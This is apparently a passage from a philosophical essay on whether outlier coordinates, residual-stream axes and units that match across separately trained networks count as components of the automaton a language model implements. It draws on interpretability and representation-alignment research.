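The evidence is now fairly strong that the outliers do something, so we can't ignore them when we specify an automaton. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found coordinates that are large for most tokens in Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. They argue that models use these coordinates to control the scale of everything else.

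Suppose the stream is (0, 3, 4). RMSNorm divides it by its root mean square, 2.89, to give (0, 1.04, 1.39). If the first coordinate rises to 12, the root mean square becomes 7.51 and the result is (1.60, 0.40, 0.53). The second and third coordinates have shrunk by more than half, although their values in the stream haven't changed. If the gain on the first coordinate is close to zero, its rise affects the next layer only through this shrinkage. Qiu and colleagues observed such gains. In one of their models, coordinate 304 was the outlier, and its gain fell as low as 0.004 while most others stayed near 1.

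They tested the idea by training models with two billion parameters. Capping every stream value at 100 made training fail, and a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006. Replacing normalization with a function that acts on each coordinate separately reduced the largest activation from about 6,000 to 73 but raised the loss by 0.259. Adding an explicit gate for rescaling the normalized activity reduced the largest activation from about 2,800 to 430 and slightly lowered the loss. Models apparently rely on this rescaling and produce outliers when they have no better way to do it. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gives further evidence for this, since models with a redesigned residual stream developed the outliers again in a new place.

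Kaul and colleagues suspect instead that outlier coordinates are artifacts of the training algorithm and represent nothing meaningful in the input. Both views can be right, because an outlier can rescale the other values without lying along a stored axis. Rotation preserves the length that RMSNorm depends on, so a large value along any direction would shrink the rest just as much, as long as the reading matrices mostly ignored that direction.

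McClendon and colleagues have evidence that length is also what matters during training. They enlarged either the largest coordinate or the sixteen largest, raising the root mean square by the same amount either way. Further training removed 73% of the excess in the first case and 71% in the second. So the rescaling has a function, but its alignment with one coordinate looks like a by-product of training.

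### Whether the origin of an axis matters

Chalmers's definition of implementation concerns what a system's parts would do, not how the system came about. Suppose one engineer trains a model with Adam and another arrives at the same weights by training with SGD and then rotating the result. The two models have the same transitions and implement the same automata. If a coordinate is a component in one, it is a component in the other, so being produced by Adam cannot make an axis a component.

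Some philosophers define functions by history. On their view, hearts are for pumping blood because pumping helped earlier hearts persist. A functionalist could apply this to networks and say that a component is whatever training shaped for a purpose. Even then, the favored axes would probably not qualify, because side effects, such as the thumping noise hearts make, are not functions. Elhage and colleagues found that their rotated models learned equally well without outliers along the stream's stored axes, and concluded that the alignment was more a side effect than a necessity.

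The better argument for favored axes is based on the weights that training has left in the network, which determine the automaton's update rules. In Kaul and colleagues' models, the largest weights acted on the outlier coordinates. Together with the tiny gains, this gives an outlier a distinctive causal profile: a few large weights write to it, later layers hardly read it directly, and it affects almost everything through normalization. Someone who chooses components by their causal roles has good reason to include it.

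However, that profile belongs to a direction, and a rotated copy of the model also has that direction. Alignment with a stored axis makes the direction easier for researchers to find, but it is no further reason to count the direction as a component.

The distribution of activity is a weaker basis for choosing components. Kurtosis describes the values that occur when a model reads ordinary text, whereas a CSA's transition table covers every combination of substates, regardless of how often each occurs. A network's kurtosis could therefore change with its inputs while its table stayed the same. The distribution would matter if a functionalist restricted the automaton to states that the network normally reaches, but that would weaken the definition of implementation, as restricting it to sparse combinations of directions would.

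Alignment does matter in practice when engineers store a model at low precision. When Kaul and colleagues rounded the weights of GPT-2 XL to four bits, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 23 to about 8,000. The perplexity of their own model of similar size, trained with OrthoAdam and the modified softmax, rose only from 13.3 to 13.6. Chalmers requires a system to follow its transitions reliably when conditions vary a little, so one could say that outliers along stored axes make a model a more fragile implementation. This fragility affects how well the hardware implements an automaton, but it gives no reason to think that those axes are the automaton's components.

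Accepting the outlier coordinates as components would still leave most of the stream to divide. In Elhage and colleagues' model, at least 1,220 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer were not outliers. The outliers' extreme values alone are no reason to divide the activity in the remaining dimensions along the stored axes.

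## Whether separately trained networks settle on the same axes

The order of a layer's units is arbitrary, so it matters little that the largest coordinate of the residual stream can have a different index in each training run. It is more useful to ask whether the units in one network have counterparts in another that respond to the same inputs. If separately trained networks repeatedly learn the same units, the axes look less like a storage convention. Such agreement is therefore a possible reason, alongside architecture and training, to call a basis privileged.

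Suppose a network has two units whose activities on four inputs are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). If a second network has the same two units in the opposite order, each unit correlates perfectly with its counterpart in the other network. Rotating the second network's axes by 45 degrees changes its units' activities to (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41) and (0, −1.41, 1.41, 0), and neither unit then has an absolute correlation above 0.71 with any unit of the first network. The rotation preserves the distances between the four activity vectors, so the two networks still have the same geometry even though their axes now differ.

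The researchers who compare networks in this way do not discuss automata, so any conclusion about components is an inference from their results.

### Early tests with image classifiers

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights. They matched the units of the two networks so that their activities agreed as much as possible. An agreement score of 1 would mean that both networks had the same units in a different order. Scores stayed far below 1 and barely changed when the networks were made up to 32 times as wide. Trained pairs agreed less than untrained pairs, except among the narrowest networks.

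They also rotated the activity just before a layer's nonlinearity, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. Accuracy stayed well below the original 92%, and when they did this to successive layers, the result was about as bad as leaving those layers untrained. So a network needs axes that suit its nonlinearities, but many different sets of axes seem to work equally well.

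Agreement did rise when Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into the other, froze them and trained the rest from new random weights. It rose in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

Later work suggests that some axes are better than others. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. The networks that matched the reference were more accurate, whichever layer the researchers chose. However, the measure of alignment also depends on what whole groups of units represent, so the networks that avoided the reference may have lost useful information as well as useful axes.

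Networks can learn the same features even when their units agree poorly. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, ask whether superposition, in which features share neurons so that a network can represent more of them, distorts comparisons between units. For example, a neuron in one network might respond to snouts and wheels, and a neuron in another to snouts and doors. The two neurons would match poorly even though both networks represent snouts, each as a direction rather than a single unit.

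### Why a kink survives an affine map

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that under certain conditions the units of two networks must match. They compare the activity just before a layer's nonlinearity, written z in network A. The networks are weakly aligned at that layer if some affine map E(z) = Tz + a, where T is a matrix and a is a constant vector, turns A's activity into B's for every input in the task. The map must send different vectors to different vectors, but it can mix all the units. The networks are strongly aligned if each unit of A also corresponds to a single unit of B, apart from a constant factor.

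Weak alignment looks like a much looser requirement, since any rotation satisfies it. The theorem connects the two through the nonlinearity. With ReLU, a unit is "used" if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its zero point and the next layer gives its output some weight. If A and B are weakly aligned both at this layer and at the next one, then every used unit of A has its own counterpart in B. (The theorem also assumes that no two units of the same network switch on and off at exactly the same places.)

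For example, suppose A has two units, z₁ and z₂, and B has the same activity rotated by 45 degrees, so that its units are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. The networks are weakly aligned before ReLU. Now suppose z₂ stays at 1 while z₁ rises from −0.5 to 0.5.

| z₁ | A's first unit after ReLU | B's units after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.35 and 1.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.06 and 0.35 |

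A's output is flat and then rises, so it has a kink at z₁ = 0. B's outputs change by the same amount at each step, because both of its units stay positive. An affine map turns equal steps into equal steps, so it can't produce A's kink from B's outputs. A one-to-one affine map can't remove the kink from A's outputs either, because it would have to send a nonzero change of slope to zero. The networks therefore cannot be weakly aligned at the next layer.

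To avoid the mismatch, the kinks of the two networks must be in the same places. A's kink lies along the line where z₁ is zero, so some unit of B must be zero along that line too. Two affine functions that are zero on the same line are multiples of each other, so that unit of B is a multiple of z₁. The multiple can be negative, since ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(−z₁) have kinks in the same place.

Godfrey and colleagues' result about permitted matrices has a similar basis, but it concerns rewriting the weights of one network, whereas Yamins and Nayebi compare networks whose weights may have nothing in common. They also prove a version of their result for softplus, which has no kinks, using the curvature each unit contributes.

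### How many units must match

The theorem gives a lower bound on the proportion of A's units that have a match:

matched proportion ≥ m/d.

In this bound, d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the fewest units that a network of the same architecture can use and still do the task equally well. Yamins and Nayebi treat m as a measure of how hard the task is. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 600, at least 60% of the layer's units match. If 20 units are enough, the bound guarantees only 2%, although more may match.

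They don't calculate m for any real network, but they expect m/d to be moderate or high in many. One reason is that language models keep improving as developers make them larger, which suggests that the added capacity is useful. This evidence is indirect, because larger models usually have more layers as well as more units per layer. They suggest more direct tests, such as removing units or retraining networks with narrower layers.

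Real networks are never perfectly aligned, so the proof also covers the approximate case. Once the errors in weak alignment at two neighboring layers are small enough, every unit that the task requires comes close to matching.

Both versions assume that the networks are weakly aligned at neighboring layers. A second theorem, which Yamins and Nayebi call "zippering", removes most of this assumption. If two networks are weakly aligned only at their final layer, agreement spreads backward through the earlier layers, and the units match at each one. The networks must be minimal, which roughly means that no layer contains redundant units. The theorem also excludes a set of exceptional weights that randomly chosen weights would almost never fall in. Training does not choose weights at random, but Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect it to favor the exceptional cases, and they leave the question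 open.

Brown and colleagues' classifiers learned the same task, but their units matched poorly, so the networks must not have met some condition of the theorems. They were wide networks trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, so they may have had many more units than the task required. Spare units probably don't explain all of the mismatch, because wider networks have more of them and should have matched less well, but agreement stayed nearly constant as width increased.

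Another measurement suggests that units match only partly across training runs. In networks similar to AlexNet, an early image classifier, activity from different runs is close to linearly related before each nonlinearity and much less so after it. If each unit's activity in one run equaled that of a unit in another run times a positive factor, the linear relation would survive ReLU, because scaling the input to ReLU by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. Many units in these networks must therefore lack such a counterpart. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that activity irrelevant to the task differs between runs, and that the next layer's weights filter it out.

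### Which parts of a transformer must match

In a transformer, the theorem applies separately to each MLP layer and each attention layer. If a layer's input and its output to the residual stream are both weakly aligned across two models, each used MLP neuron in one model has a counterpart in the other. The proof assumes ReLU or softplus activations, but many current language models use gated MLP layers.

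Attention heads can also match, but only as whole heads. The theorem identifies a head's attention pattern and output, but not the coordinates of its queries, keys or values, because a change of basis inside the head doesn't change its behavior. It also requires that each head do something no other head in the same model does, and that this function not be split across several heads in the other model.

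The residual stream's coordinates need not match at all between networks. Yamins and Nayebi prove this with an equivalent copy of a network that has its residual stream in a different basis. The two streams are perfectly aligned in the weak sense, but a typical change of basis makes every new coordinate a mixture of several old ones.

So the theorem picks out the same parts of a transformer as the transformer's symmetries did, because a change of basis that the weights can absorb always gives two equally good networks with different axes. Yamins and Nayebi use their result to explain why an earlier study of vision transformers found little sign of shared axes. That study examined the residual stream, where they see no reason to expect shared axes.

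### Matching the units of twelve language models

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that the residual streams of separately trained language models agree slightly more along their stored axes than along others. They studied twelve models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia. Three of the models were Mamba models, which use a different architecture from transformers.

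To compare two models, they gave both the same 627 sentences and recorded the residual stream after each block. They averaged the activity over each sentence's tokens, leaving out the first token and often the last, whose activity was so large that it would have inflated the results. The comparison then had four steps:

1. For each unit in one model, use 60% of the sentences to find the unit in the other model whose activity correlates with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively.
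2. Measure the correlation of each matched pair on sentences kept aside for testing, and average over all the pairs.
3. Apply a random rotation to the second model's activity and repeat the first two steps. Average the results over ten such rotations.
4. Search for the rotation that gives the best match, and score it on the same test sentences.

Rotation leaves the geometry unchanged, so any difference between the rotated and unrotated scores must come from the axes. Several units in one model can match the same unit in the other, so models of different widths can be compared.

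One small Pythia model was compared with the eleven other models and with a copy of itself trained from a different random start. The average correlation was 0.27 along the stored axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. Rotation lowered the correlation in all twelve comparisons, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The two Pythia models had the highest correlation, at 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for models from different families.

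The effect is consistent but small. A random rotation preserves more than nine tenths of the score, so most of the agreement comes from the models' shared geometry. At a correlation of 0.27, a unit's best partner accounts for only about 7% of its variation, compared with about 6% for a rotated partner.

De Varda and colleagues ran the same test against brain scans of nine people who had read these sentences. They matched each voxel (a small block of tissue) in the brain's language areas to the model unit that best predicted its response.

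| Sentences | Stored axes | After a random rotation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (384) | 0.065 | 0.054 | about 17% |
| Second experiment (243) | 0.071 | 0.052 | about 27% |

Low scores are unsurprising, since even the most reliable voxels responded very differently to the same sentence in different sessions. All twelve models scored lower after rotation in both experiments. But a voxel averages over many neurons, so the result doesn't show that units in a language model match neurons in a brain.

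The best rotation scored higher than the stored axes for every model and target. The difference was large when the target was another model or a linguistic feature, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and smaller for the brain data. In the first experiment, with all the language voxels included, random rotations scored 0.037, the stored axes 0.044 and the best rotation 0.057.

The best rotation should have some advantage over the stored axes, because the researchers fitted it to the target. But a single rotation fitted to 16 linguistic tasks at once did about as well as separate rotations for each task. One set of axes would therefore have suited all these features much better than the stored ones. The researchers call the stored axes "partially canonical", meaning better than arbitrary but far from the best available.

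They also compared two training runs of Pythia models at each of five sizes, using 29 checkpoints saved during training. Before training, the difference between stored and rotated axes averaged 0.003, not statistically distinguishable from zero. It reached 0.014 by the end, and most of the growth came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps. In the larger models, total agreement between units peaked early and then fell, so the growing difference is not just a by-product of the models becoming more alike.

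Sensory systems show a stronger preference for particular axes. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that axes are consistent between people, between artificial networks with different architectures, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. The full study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, covers vision and hearing, where the stored axes come much closer to the best rotation than they do in language models.

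De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require one set of units to serve many purposes, from grammar to reasoning. Another possible reason is that the researchers tested coordinates of the residual stream, which do not pass through an elementwise nonlinearity, whereas units in a convolutional network normally do. Running the same test on the MLP neurons of language models would help separate the two explanations.

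### How the theorem and the measurements fit together

The measurements are consistent with the theorem, because Yamins and Nayebi prove only that aligned models can have unrelated residual coordinates. The rotated copies are possible networks, but training may rarely produce them. Training or some detail of the architecture must therefore explain the small preference for stored axes.

Adam's bias toward the stored axes may help explain agreement between models, but it isn't enough on its own. Adam might align features with the axes in every model, but different features in each. The stored axes of two models would agree only if the same features tended to align with them in both.

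De Varda and colleagues propose that residual coordinates get their tuning from MLP neurons. If a coordinate receives 0.9 times the activity of one neuron and only small contributions from the others, its activity will mostly follow that neuron's. If a second model has a matching neuron that writes mainly to one of its own coordinates, the two coordinates will correlate, even though no nonlinearity acts on either. A rotation would mix each coordinate with hundreds of others and weaken the correlation.

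This proposal would reconcile the theorem with the data, because the theorem predicts matching neurons and the coordinates would only reflect them. It requires that matching neurons be common and that their writing weights be concentrated on a few coordinates. Nobody has yet tested both conditions together. De Varda and colleagues suggest checking whether the coordinates that match best are the ones that matching neurons write to.

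Another test would be to train networks with a rotation-equivariant algorithm. If the proposal is right and Adam concentrates the writing weights, neurons should still match across these networks, but the stream's stored axes should lose most of their advantage. Embeddings and normalization gains would also have to be handled in a rotation-equivariant way.

Even if the proposal is correct, it would give little reason to use residual coordinates as components. A coordinate that matches across networks only because one neuron writes to it adds nothing to an automaton that already includes that neuron.

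### What agreement between networks proves

De Varda and colleagues distinguish the claim that an axis recurs in independently trained systems from the claim that it corresponds to something interpretable, such as grammatical number. Their scores measure how activities vary together as models read sentences. The procedure does not involve changing units and observing the effects, so neither claim is about causes.

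An axis can recur across networks without being a causal part of them. A coordinate that tracked sentence length in every language model would score highly on a measure of recurrence even if no later layer used it. Saha and colleagues found something similar within single networks, where removing the directions that best predicted the evidence hardly affected accuracy.

De Varda and colleagues offer evidence that the stored axes are useful for reading information. When they trained simple linear readouts for linguistic features, the readouts put more of their weight on a few units than they did after random rotations. But the researchers added these readouts to the model, so the result shows where the information can be read without showing whether the model's own layers read it there.

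The theorem is better evidence about causes because it matches only used units, and a unit is used only if the next layer gives its output some weight. But we can check that condition by looking at one network alone. Used neurons are candidates for components because of what they do in their own network, and the match adds only that other networks have similar ones.

Rotation also makes it difficult to choose components by how well models agree along stored axes. If engineers rotated the stream of one of the twelve models, its agreement with the others along those axes would fall from about 0.27 to 0.25, although its layers would compute the same things as before. Anyone using this method would have to say either that the rotated model had lost some of its components or that it still had them, along directions that no longer match the stored axes. The second answer is more plausible, and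 it implies that the components are directions.

A part can also be unique to one network. Schiffman's three transformers learned modular addition with different sets of rotations, and each model used its own set to do the addition. Chalmers's definition of implementation refers only to the system itself, so which automaton a network implements does not depend on what other networks exist. Similarly, a person with an unusual brain would not lose part of their mind because nobody else's brain was organized the same way.

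A defender of convergence could reply that an axis counts if the task requires it, and that agreement between networks is only evidence of this. The requirement would hold even if only one network existed. This reply avoids making one system's components depend on other systems, but it has two problems.

Two networks can develop matching units that the task doesn't require if they share an origin. Brown and colleagues raised agreement between two networks by giving them the same early layers. Language models may also agree partly because they were trained on similar text with similar methods, even when they start from different random weights.

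The other problem is more serious for functionalists. If a system's components include only what the task requires, all systems that perform the task have the same components by definition. This again brings functionalism close to behaviorism.

Agreement is more useful for deciding whether two networks implement the same automaton. If every neuron and attention head had a counterpart with a matching update rule, two separately trained models could share an automaton at that level of detail. Existing results show much less. The theorem guarantees matches only for units that the task requires, and only on inputs from the task, whereas a CSA's table covers every combination of substates. A functionalist who thinks that a mind depends on organization at the level of neurons should therefore not infer from similar behavior that two models have the same kind of mind, even if most of their neurons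 match.
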